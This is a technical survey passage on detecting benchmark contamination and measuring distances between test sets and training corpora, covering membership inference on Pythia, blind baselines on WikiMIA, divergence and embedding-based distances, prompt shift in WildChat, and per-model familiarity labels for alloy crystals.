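A model can have a low loss on a text it has never seen if that text is easy to predict, such as a standard legal disclaimer. Several detection methods try to correct for this. One subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference model, on the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since predictable text compresses well. A third, Min-k%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words.

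Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its withheld portion, so the two groups had the same mix of sources. They used ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well each attack ranked members above non-members. The best attack on the largest model scored 0.558 across the Pile as a whole. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any source except computer code.

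They give two main reasons. First, developers train large language models on huge corpora, usually for only about one pass, so a single text leaves little trace. In a separate set of models trained for more passes, the attacks worked better as the number of passes rose. Second, withheld texts share so many phrases with the training data that the boundary between members and non-members is unclear. When the researchers kept only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data, the simple loss attack's ROC-AUC on biomedical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. The score rose because the remaining non-members were less like the training data, not because the attack had become better at detecting membership.

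The attacks also miss near copies. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with others of similar meaning. They set the loss attack's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of texts the model had not been trained on. At that threshold, it flagged only 2.5% of the altered scientific papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The attack would therefore flag a slightly reworded test item less often than one the model had never seen.

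One of the strongest attacks, LiRA, trains many reference models, some with the item in question and some without, and checks which group the target model's loss on that item resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled LiRA to models with up to one billion parameters, using over 20 billion tokens of training text, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They describe weaker attacks, which don't train reference models, as brittle. But an outside evaluator can seldom afford to train many copies of a large model, and would also need data like the developer's.

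*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on large language models, but only when many documents are tested together. Suppose documents from the training data score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average than other documents. That difference is too small to judge one document reliably, but the mean of 1,000 independent documents has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the difference becomes detectable. This approach suits benchmarks because a test set usually has many items. However, averaging reduces only random noise. If the documents differ from the comparison group in some other way, such as their date, the average will reflect that difference too.

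### Baselines that never consult the model

Such differences explain many of the reported successes of membership inference. Researchers studying a closed model usually have no withheld data from its training distribution, so they collect likely members and likely non-members themselves. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets used to evaluate attacks. On every one, a simple method that used only the data, without any model, did better than the best published attack.

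WikiMIA is the clearest example. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members. Das and colleagues identified 52.3% by checking only whether the latest date in the text was before 2023. A classifier based on which words each page contained identified 94.7%.

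The other datasets had less obvious differences. The table shows the percentage of members found in four of them with a false-positive rate of at most 1%:

| Dataset | Best published attack | Method that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Scientific papers, February against March 2023 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 18.8 | 55.1 |
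| LAION images with captions | 2.5 | 8.9 |

For the first row, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even a one-month gap can be detected in the text, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely to contain certain terms, such as "GPT-4", which came out that month. The LAION dataset's creators had tried to make members and non-members hard to tell apart, but the words of the captions still revealed some members.

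An attack could succeed in these evaluations just by distinguishing old text from new, so the results don't show whether the attacks extract anything from the models. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models with a known random split between training and withheld data, such as those trained on the Pile. Duan and colleagues used this kind of split, so their near-chance results are a better guide to how well the attacks work.

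### Watching how a model adapts

*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a forecasting model has already seen a dataset by briefly fine-tuning the model on it, rather than relying only on a single measurement of its loss. The idea is that a model that has already learned the data should improve quickly with only small changes to its parameters.

They fine-tune for ten passes over the data. After each pass t they record the loss ℓₜ and the distance wₜ that the parameters in the main part of the model have moved from their starting values. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, they then compute

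dₜ = (ℓ₀ − ℓₜ) / ℓ₀  and  aₜ = dₜ / wₜ

Here dₜ is the relative fall in the loss and aₜ is the adaptation efficiency. If the loss falls by 30%, the efficiency is 0.15 when the parameters move two units and 0.05 when they move six.

An easy dataset also lets a model improve quickly, so the researchers repeat the procedure with four reference models that have never been trained on time series. Two are small networks with random starting values, one combines classical statistical methods, and one is a model pre-trained on photographs. A logistic regression uses the differences and ratios between the tested model's results and those of the reference models to estimate the probability that the dataset was in the pre-training corpus. To avoid false positives, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score of any clean dataset used for calibration.

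Li and colleagues tested the detector on six models and 137 datasets. They measured its agreement with the correct labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. The detector averaged 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.090, while the best of the simpler, loss-only methods averaged 0.055. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on exposed and clean datasets, was 0.603, against 0.5 for guessing. The improvement is probably real, but the detector is far too weak to determine whether a particular model trained on a particular dataset.

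The labels are uncertain. Li and colleagues counted a dataset as exposed only if official documentation identified it as training data for the model, and they treated all others as clean. By this rule, Moirai 1 had seen 132 of the 137 datasets, which leaves only five clean ones for setting and testing its threshold. TiRex's documentation lists GIFT-Eval's pre-training collection as a source, yet they labelled only 19 datasets as exposed for TiRex. They labelled 117 as exposed for Moirai 2, which trained on part of the same collection. TiRex may have used a smaller part, or some of the labels may be wrong, which would make a good detector look worse than it is.

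The researchers also ran the detector on 50 datasets from TIME, a benchmark assembled after the six models came out. It correctly left 97.3% of the 300 combinations of model and dataset unflagged. False alarms are therefore rare on new data, but this test doesn't measure whether the detector catches data a model has seen, since a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues tested forecasting models on their verified rain-gauge records and found that four loss-based scores did no better than chance. Neither did parameter movement alone, which is only one of this detector's signals.

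### Presence, absence and sampling

A single long match in the released training files is enough to show that the developer had a test item. To show that an item is absent, an evaluator would have to search all of the training data for every form the item could take, including translations, paraphrases and rescaled copies. Claims of absence therefore usually rest on weaker evidence than claims of presence. Yang and colleagues could check readings value by value for the gauges that were in the corpus, but they had only the lists of datasets for the gauges they treated as absent. They would have missed a copy under another name.

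The main exception is data newer than the model, such as the 2026 page views that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. The model can't have been trained on such data, whatever its developer has disclosed.

Even a verified match shows only that the item was available for training. Developers sample from their corpora at random, often with different weights for different sources, and may stop before using everything. If a developer trains on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 500 billion, at least 40% of the corpus goes unused. Forecasting models usually train on short stretches cut from long series, so they may never see a whole test window at once. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos saw each day of the rain-gauge records about once in unmixed form, but had only about a 1 in 551 chance of seeing any particular 576-day test window as a single stretch.

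## Measuring the distance between a test set and a training corpus

Evaluators compute a distance between a test set and a training corpus to estimate how much material similar to the test items the corpus contains. Searching the corpus can show only whether it contains the items themselves. To compute the distance, evaluators represent each item as, for example, a list of its words or an embedding, then apply a formula that compares the two collections. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reviews and classifies the many formulas that statisticians have proposed. Machine learning researchers regularly use only a few of them, and these can rank the same datasets differently.

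### Word frequencies

The simplest distances for text compare how often each word occurs. Let P(w) be the share of the test set's words that are the word w, and Q(w) the same share for the corpus. The cross-entropy is

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(w) · log Q(w)

summed over all words. A word adds a lot to it if it is common in the test set and rare in the corpus. The lowest possible value is the test set's own entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(w) · log P(w), which occurs when both sets have the same word frequencies. The amount above this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

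D(P ‖ Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ P(w) · log (P(w) / Q(w))

Suppose a language has only three words. The test set below has an entropy of 0.943 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| | "the" | "atom" | "goal" | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |
| Corpus A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.967 | 0.024 |
| Corpus B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.559 | 0.615 |

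Corpus B is much further from the test set, mainly because "atom" makes up 40% of the test words but only 5% of the corpus.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the test set and corpus B changes it from 0.615 to 0.444. It is also infinite if the corpus lacks even one test word, so researchers usually add one to every word's count first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by measuring how far each set is from the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2, and taking the mean of D(P ‖ M) and D(Q ‖ M). It is 0.006 for corpus A and 0.117 for corpus B, and can't exceed log 2, or 0.693.

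All of these measures ignore word order. Shuffling the words of every test question would make the questions unanswerable and leave the distance unchanged.

### Ten benchmarks and four pre-training corpora

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, tested whether word frequencies alone can predict which pre-training corpus gives the best benchmark scores. They trained language models of 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters from scratch, on subsets of 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens. The text came from four web corpora: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and, at the smallest scale only, OpenWebText. They tested the models zero-shot on ten benchmarks. They also computed each benchmark's cross-entropy under each corpus, splitting the text into words at spaces.

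The table shows the percentage of correct answers the largest models gave on ARC Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a description).

| Corpus | ARC Easy: cross-entropy | ARC Easy: score | HellaSwag: cross-entropy | HellaSwag: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.65 | 11.21 | 46.63 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.20 | 11.06 | 48.48 |
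| C4 | 11.65 | 60.77 | 11.04 | 49.02 |

On all ten benchmarks, the corpus with the lowest cross-entropy gave the best score and the one with the highest gave the worst. Over 99.8% of the words in each benchmark occurred in every corpus, so unseen words can't explain this. The corpora differed in how often those words appeared. Chung and Kim conclude that many common benchmarks are "only weakly out-of-distribution" for models trained on such corpora, and that learning the statistical patterns of a corpus can account for much of a good score.

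The ten correct orderings are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. The large models used only three corpora, which can be ordered in six ways, and only three of those orders occur. Five benchmarks, including ARC Easy, share one order, and all five consist of science or exam questions. HellaSwag and PIQA share a second order, and the other three benchmarks share a third. If we count each group as one independent test, the chance of getting all three right by luck is 1 in 216, which is still decent evidence of a real association.

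This result isn't evidence that word frequencies cause the scores. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, so it contains more scientific words but also more explanations of science, and a model could learn the answers from those explanations. General quality is a less likely explanation, because C4 is the older corpus and still did best on HellaSwag and PIQA. To separate the effect of words from that of content, researchers would have to change a corpus's word frequencies without adding relevant information. Chung and Kim propose, but do not test, a similar approach of generating synthetic text with words that are common in a benchmark but rare in the corpus.

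On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the largest models scored 25.23%, 24.58% and 23.77%. Random guessing gives 25% on average, so the order of these scores is almost no evidence of what the models learned from each corpus.

Scores also rose when cross-entropy did not change. The 400-million-parameter model's ARC Easy score rose from 57.00% to 62.42% when its training data grew from 8.5 billion to 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while the cross-entropy stayed at 11.19. Chung and Kim attribute this to the model seeing each word more often, especially rare words. That may be part of the reason, but more text also contains more facts and more examples of grammar and reasoning. The same model scored 56.78% after training on 26 billion tokens of DCLM, so tripling the data raised the score about as much as choosing the closer corpus, FineWeb-Edu, did.

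On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark where a model has to prefer the correct sentence of a pair, the pattern reversed. DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy (12.42) and scored 61.01%, while FineWeb-Edu had the highest (12.87) and scored 80.89%. Chung and Kim also found no consistent relation across languages for a model trained on DCLM. That comparison is hard to interpret because languages differ in entropy and one of those compared, Chinese, doesn't put spaces between words.

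The results don't fully support the phrase "weakly out-of-distribution". They show that closer corpora tend to give better scores. But if a benchmark were in-distribution for all three corpora, we would expect the choice of corpus to matter little, and on ARC Easy it made a difference of 13 points. The published figures are cross-entropies, which include the benchmark's own entropy, so they don't measure the size of the divergence. Chung and Kim advise against comparing the values of different benchmarks. For instance, ARC Challenge is harder than ARC Easy, but its cross-entropy is slightly lower under every corpus.

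They give two reasons for using single words instead of sequences. The first is that the cross-entropy for sequences includes an extra term for the influence of words further back than the sequence reaches, and this term is positive even if the test set and corpus have identical distributions. But the term depends only on the test set, so it cancels out when we compare several corpora on one benchmark. The second reason is better. The amount of text needed to estimate sequence frequencies grows exponentially with sequence length.

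### Distances between embeddings

Word counts treat "physician" and "doctor" as unrelated, and they don't apply to images. Embeddings solve both problems by placing similar items close together. In the formulas below, x₁, …, xₙ are the embeddings of a sample from the corpus and y₁, …, yₘ are those of the test items.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the similarity of items within each set with their similarity across the two sets. It needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate:

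MMD² = average k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + average k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 · average k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two averages leave out comparisons of an item with itself. The result is about 0 if both samples come from the same distribution.

The kernel determines which differences the measure can detect. As *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains, a Gaussian kernel gives a distance of zero only if the two distributions are identical, which is not true of a linear kernel. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with half of the corpus at −1, half at +1, and every test item at 0. A linear kernel compares only the means, so MMD² is 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 1, it is 0.355. The result also depends on σ, which researchers often set to the median distance between all pairs of items, a rule described in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026). Embeddings often have hundreds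 or thousands of dimensions, and the test becomes less likely to detect a real difference as the number of dimensions grows, which is the subject of *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2014).

**A classifier two-sample test** asks how well a classifier can tell the two sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label equal numbers of corpus items 0 and test items 1, shuffle them, and set some aside. They train a classifier on the rest and report its accuracy on the items set aside:

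accuracy = (number of items assigned to the correct set) / (number of items set aside)

If the distributions are the same, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 items set aside, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.6 percentage points, so 55% would be strong evidence of a difference. Accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD, and the classifier's most confident predictions show which items differ most. However, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the items used for training can't count towards the result, and that accuracy is a coarse statistic that can miss small differences. The classifier can also succeed for a trivial reason. If every test question ends with four lettered options and no corpus document does, it will reach 100% whatever the questions are about.

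**Optimal transport** measures how far items would have to move to turn one set into the other. A transport plan π states how much of each corpus item goes to each test item, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W = minimum over π of Σ πᵢⱼ · d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Suppose a corpus has items at 0 and 4, and a test set has items at 3 and 5. The plan with the smallest average distance moves 0 to 3 and 4 to 5, for an average of 2. Moving 0 to 5 and 4 to 3 would average 3.

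Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, extended this to labelled data. The cost of moving an item with features x and label y to one with features x′ and label y′ is

dᵖ((x, y), (x′, y′)) = dᵖ(x, x′) + dᵖ(y, y′)

where p is usually 1 or 2. The distance between two labels is itself a transport distance, between all the items with label y and all those with label y′. This works even if the datasets have no labels in common, such as a set of digits and a set of letters, as *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) points out. It also means that the names of the labels don't matter. If one dataset called every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", its distance from the original would be zero.

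The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi suggest approximating each label's items with a Gaussian distribution. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that this approximation keeps only the mean and covariance, and may therefore be inaccurate.

In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this distance to predict how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on a related dataset, such as sketches, and tested them on ImageNet again. ImageNet accuracy tended to be lower when the fine-tuning data was further from ImageNet. For ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation ranged from −0.64 to −0.77 across four pre-trained models. The plotted comparison has only five fine-tuning datasets, and a correlation across five points must be stronger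 than about −0.88 to be statistically significant. The distance did not consistently correlate with accuracy on the other out-of-distribution datasets, which someone testing generalisation would most want to predict.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** compares each test item only with the most similar item in the corpus:

d(yⱼ) = minimum over i of ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖

Evaluators can report the average over all test items or the value for each one. They can also compare items by the words they share. In a study of filters for unsafe prompts, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses the highest Jaccard similarity between a test prompt and any training prompt. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Prompts with the words {steal, car, keys} and {steal, car, radio, night} share two of five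 words, so their similarity is 0.4.

Measuring the distance from a test item to the closest training document requires searching the whole corpus. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 100 that closely resemble the test item, a random sample of a million will miss all of them about 90% of the time. This measure also ignores how common the similar material is, so one close match counts as much as a million.

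**MAUVE** began as a way to compare machine-written text with human text. It groups the embeddings from both sets into clusters and records the share of each set in each cluster, giving two lists of shares, P and Q. It then mixes them in every proportion λ between 0 and 1,

R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and computes the KL divergence of P and of Q from each mixture. Each divergence D becomes exp(−cD), where c is a fixed constant, and plotting one of these values against the other for all λ gives a curve. MAUVE is the area under that curve. It is 1 if the shares are identical and close to 0 if the sets have almost no clusters in common. One divergence reflects test material that is missing from the corpus, and the other reflects corpus material that is missing from the test set. MAUVE can't detect differences between items in the same cluster, and the result depends on the number of clusters.

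### How the measures respond to the same change

These measures would react very differently to the three situations below.

| Measure | The test set resembles 1% of the corpus exactly and the rest not at all | The test set is already far from the corpus and moves twice as far away | 1% of the test items become very unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gaussian, fixed width) | Large | Almost no change | Small rise |
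| Classifier accuracy | Up to 99.5% | No change | At most 50.5%, if the sets were identical before |
| Optimal transport | Large | Roughly doubles | Rises with how far the items move |
| Nearest neighbour | Close to 0 | Roughly doubles | Small rise on average, but the list shows which items changed |
| MAUVE | Close to 0, meaning very different | No change | Almost no change |

Models trained on web-scale data are often given test sets that resemble only 1% of the corpus. One per cent of a trillion tokens is ten billion, enough for a model to learn a good deal about a subject such as chemistry. Chemistry questions would then be in-domain in the everyday sense, but every measure except nearest-neighbour distance would place them far from the corpus. The KL divergence, for example, would be log 100, or 4.6 nats, if the other 99% of the corpus had no words in common with the test set. Evaluators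 who know the sources in the corpus can avoid this problem by measuring the distance to each one separately.

The measures can also give conflicting results on real datasets. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared Dolma, a large general corpus, with collections of text on music, chemistry and mathematics, using MAUVE, a classifier test and Jensen–Shannon divergence for single words, pairs and triples. When the researchers varied the amount of Japanese text in a controlled way, all five measures correlated strongly (above 0.85 in absolute value) with the benefit of including specialised data in pre-training. But the measures gave different results for which of the three collections was closest to Dolma, and none ranked the three correctly by that benefit. The measures may therefore be reliable for comparing different amounts of one kind of data, but much less so for comparing different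 kinds.

### Shift in user prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared distance with performance. They used WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, with the models' responses. They kept about 479,000 prompts classified as English and divided them in three ways: into 12 periods, into eight user groups based on how early people joined and how much they wrote, and into nine regions, such as California and Tokyo. They then paired training data from one part with test data from another, which gave 192 settings.

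They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts and responses for each period or user group, and 5,000 for each region. In each setting, they compared the fine-tuned model with an "oracle" model fine-tuned on data from the same part as the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better response to each of 100 test prompts.

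To measure the shift, they compared 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts using four measures:

- MAUVE, with embeddings taken from the model being tested.
- The Δ-score, Pr[D(x) ≤ D(y)], where D is a measure of how central a text is among the training prompts, x is a random training prompt and y is a random test prompt. It is 0.5 if there is no shift, and lower if the test prompts are less typical.
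- Perplexity, exp(L), where L is the fine-tuned model's average loss per token on the test text. It is high if the model finds the text hard to predict.
- BLEU, which combines the shares of one set's sequences of one to four words that also occur in the other set, with a penalty for differences in length.

The table gives averages over the three models, with a baseline from random samples of all the prompts. It leaves out ties.

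| Prompts divided by | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Won against oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | | |

The perplexities must be on a different scale from the formula's values, since the formula can't give a value below 1. The random baseline is useful because even two samples of the same data differ slightly. Evaluators can also use such variation to set a cut-off, as *OODBench* (2026) does with its 95th percentile.

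Seegmiller and Preum conclude that even moderate shifts are associated with large losses in performance, averaging 73%. In the time settings, both the shift and the loss rate grew as the gap between training and test periods widened. In the region settings, the Tokyo model did relatively well on prompts from California, which were closer to its training data than most (a MAUVE of 0.54), but it still lost 77% of comparisons.

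Across the three divisions, though, distance did not predict performance well. By all four measures, the shift was smallest between user groups, yet models did worse than the oracle there almost as often as between regions, and about twice as often as over time. The design of the comparison may partly explain this. In the time settings, the oracle trained on everything up to and including the test period, so its data often came from many of the same periods as the other model's. In the other settings, the two models trained on separate groups of people.

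Repeated prompts may also have helped the oracle. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but found that some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. Versions of one template could therefore occur in both the oracle's training data and the test prompts, which would be indirect leakage. The loss rates measure the advantage of training on the same group of users, and some of that advantage may come from these near copies rather than the group's general style.

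### The choice of representation

A distance describes two sets of representations, so it can change when the data stays the same. Hwang and colleagues computed the transport distance between ImageNet and several other datasets twice, using the raw pixels and then the features from a trained vision model. The two scales are not comparable, but the rankings are:

| Dataset | Distance in pixels (× 100,000) | Distance in features (× 1,000) |
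|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs chosen to match ImageNet) | 0.53 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| ObjectNet (objects with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 0.48 | 1.89 |

When distance is measured in pixels, the drawings are by far the furthest from ImageNet, and ObjectNet is closer than the photographs that were meant to match ImageNet. When distance is measured in features, ObjectNet is the furthest. The pixel distance mostly reflects colour and brightness, which are similar in ObjectNet's and ImageNet's photographs. The features came from a network trained to recognise objects, so viewpoint and background have more influence on the feature distance.

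The measured distance can also differ between similar models. Seegmiller and Preum took embeddings from each model they tested. For the time settings, the average Δ-score was 0.496 with Llama3-8B's embeddings, almost the same as for random samples, but 0.405 with Qwen2.5-14B's. An evaluator using only Llama would have concluded from this measure that the prompts had hardly changed.

General-purpose text embeddings may also be too coarse. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* found that, across 89 language model benchmarks, the semantic similarity of the questions stayed within a narrow middle range, although the benchmarks covered very different subjects. Some researchers therefore compare items by a model's answers to them. In *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), this method recovered the subjects of benchmark questions better than embeddings of the questions did.

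The right representation depends on the purpose. In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) use a model's scores on one dataset to predict its scores on another. This requires a representation that keeps the information the scores depend on, and the first dataset has to cover the region where the second lies. Dropping relevant information can make two very different datasets look identical, while keeping everything, as raw pixels do, can let irrelevant differences dominate the distance.

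### Distance and difficulty

Even with a good representation, a larger distance need not mean a harder test. Suppose a model trains on three topics in the proportions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and makes errors on 5%, 5% and 50% of the questions about them. On questions in the same proportions, its error rate is 9.5%. Now consider two test sets:

| Test set | Proportions | KL divergence from training | Error rate |
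|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.394 | 9.5% |
| Second | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.049 | 14% |

The first test set is eight times further from the training data than the second, but the model does no worse on it because the shift is between two topics that are equally easy for the model. The second test set is close to the training data but has twice as many questions on the hard topic.

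A small MMD does provide a limited guarantee about the model's error. MMD is the largest difference between the two sets in the average value of any function from a certain class of smooth functions. If the model's expected error at each point is such a function, a small MMD means that the average error can't change much. Optimal transport has a similar property for functions that don't change too steeply. A large distance doesn't guarantee that the error changes, because the function that differs between the sets may have nothing to do with the errors. The guarantee for small distances fails if the correct answers have changed. In the earlier example of Messi's team, the question is the same in both years, so any distance based on questions alone would be zero even though the answer changed.

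*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) avoids this gap between distance and difficulty by defining the shift as the change in a model's expected loss from one distribution to the other. This directly measures how much the model's performance changes, but it can't explain a poor score, because the definition already includes the model's performance. A test set of harder questions from the same sources would count as shifted.

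Test items that resemble the training data may also be easier, as Brown and colleagues suspected of the PIQA items they flagged for GPT-3. *Our Own Jev* (2026), which describes models trained to answer questions about recorded sessions, gives clearer evidence. Of the 200 test sessions, 56 overlapped with the training data. A model that had not trained on any of the sessions answered one of the questions correctly for 83.9% of the overlapping sessions but only 68.1% of the others.

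## Labelling each dataset separately for each model

To turn a count of matching test items or a measured distance into a label such as in-domain or out-of-domain, evaluators have to decide how much resemblance is enough and apply that rule to each model's training data. The result is a table with a row for each test set and a column for each model. Results can differ greatly between models. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) found that 48.1% of its test crystals were in the training data of some models but only 2.3% were in that of others.

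### Building the table

An evaluator first chooses whether to label whole test sets or single items. One label per test set is easier to read, but a set can contain both familiar and unfamiliar items, so labelling each item and reporting the share of items with each label preserves more information. The evaluator then needs evidence of what each model trained on, which may come from searching the training corpus, a list of its sources or a statement from the developer. The evaluator uses cut-offs to turn this evidence into labels. If there is no evidence for a model on a given test set or item, that combination needs a separate label, such as "unknown".

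Suppose an evaluator wants to label three sets of exam questions for three language models. The training corpora of models A and B are public, but model C's developer has disclosed nothing about its corpus. For A and B, the evaluator can work out what share of the questions in each set have a closely related document in that model's corpus. A set counts as in-domain for a model if the share is at least 50%, moderately out-of-domain if it is between 10% and 50%, and out-of-domain if it is below 10%.

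| Questions about | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 82%, in-domain | 45%, moderately out-of-domain | Unknown |
| Tenancy law | 30%, moderately out-of-domain | 4%, out-of-domain | Unknown |
| Chess problems | 6%, out-of-domain | 12%, moderately out-of-domain | Unknown |

The law questions are more similar than the chess questions to model A's training data, but less similar to model B's. So even the order of the test sets by similarity to the training data depends on the model.

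The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. Lowering them to 40% and 5% would change two of the six known labels, making the chemistry questions in-domain for model B and the chess questions moderately out-of-domain for model A. Publishing the shares next to the labels lets readers apply their own cut-offs.

Direct leakage needs a separate entry, because the chemistry set would be labelled in-domain for model A whether the model's training corpus contained the test questions themselves or only related documents.

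The middle grade, moderately out-of-domain, is the least standardised part of the table. In the example, it depends on the share of items with a close relative in the corpus. Other evaluators define it by which features of an item are new, as Hart and Pursley do for crystals, or by whether a dataset's sources differ from those of the training data. A test set given this grade in one study could therefore be in-domain or out-of-domain in another, even for the same model.

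### Fourteen models and 1.4 million alloys

Hart and Pursley tested 14 models that predict the energy of a crystal from the arrangement of its atoms. Developers train such models on the results of density functional theory (DFT), a standard method of approximating how electrons behave in a material, and use them because they are far faster than DFT. The test set came from AFLOW, a database of DFT results that none of the models had trained on. It consists mostly of alloys that AFLOW's developers created by systematically putting different metals in each position of known crystal structures.

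Some AFLOW crystals may also be in the models' training data, because other databases contain many of the same crystals with their own DFT energies. Most of the models had trained on at least one such database (the Materials Project, Alexandria or OMat24). For each of the 1,419,259 AFLOW structures with a score, Hart and Pursley checked whether the same crystal was in each model's training data. They call a structure "familiar" to a model if it was, and "novel" if it was not.

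To find matches, a program called StructureMatcher compared every pair of structures that had the same elements in the same proportions, almost 17 million pairs across all the databases. It tried to map the atoms of one crystal onto those of the other, within set tolerances for lengths, positions and angles. The two crystals also had to belong to the same space group. This requirement removed 100,067 of the 815,539 matches between AFLOW and Alexandria.

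It would have taken less computation to give each crystal a short code based on its formula, its space group and the kinds of position its atoms occupy, and then look for identical codes. This method would have found only 73% of the AFLOW structures that match one in Alexandria, mainly because the same crystal can have more than one valid description. It would also have added 31,851 false matches.

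OMat24's developers made the dataset by displacing the atoms of existing crystals. This destroys nearly all of the crystals' symmetry, so OMat24 entries would almost never pass the space group test. Hart and Pursley instead looked for the original crystal from which each entry was made.

| Training data checked | Models | Familiar structures |
|---|---|---|
| Materials Project and Alexandria | MACE-MPA, eqV2, eSEN, SevenNet-MF | 48.1% |
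| OMat24 and Materials Project | DPA-3 | 39.6% |
| OMat24 | GRACE-2L, MACE-OMAT, Orb-v3, UMA | 38.9% |
| Materials Project | CHGNet, M3GNet, SevenNet-0, two versions of MatterSim | 2.3% |

Three of the models in the first row were also trained on OMat24, but this does not change their share, because every test structure that matched OMat24 also matched Alexandria.

If Hart and Pursley had combined all the training data and given each structure one label for all 14 models, they would have called 48.1% of the structures familiar. That would be right for the four models in the first row and wrong for the other ten. For the five models in the last row, it would be wrong by 46 percentage points, or about 650,000 structures. The error would also carry over into the results. For one kind of novel structure, CHGNet's average error was 73 meV/atom higher than on familiar structures according to its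 own labels, but only 52 higher according to the combined ones. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy.)

Hart and Pursley based some of the labels on substitutes for the real training data. Several models had trained on only a sample of Alexandria, but Hart and Pursley searched all of it, so they may have counted some structures as familiar that the models had not trained on. MatterSim's training data is private, so they used the Materials Project instead. If the private data contains crystals that the Materials Project lacks, the 2.3% share for the two MatterSim models is too low. They also did not check all of DPA-3's sources, so its share is a minimum.

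A dataset's label also depends on the unit being compared. In another test, Hart and Pursley used 50,002 arrangements of atoms that OMat24's developers had withheld from training. The models were not trained on these arrangements, but the training data includes other distortions of most of the same crystals. The test items are therefore unseen if the unit is the arrangement, but most of them count as seen for the models trained on OMat24 if the unit is the crystal.

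### Grades of novelty

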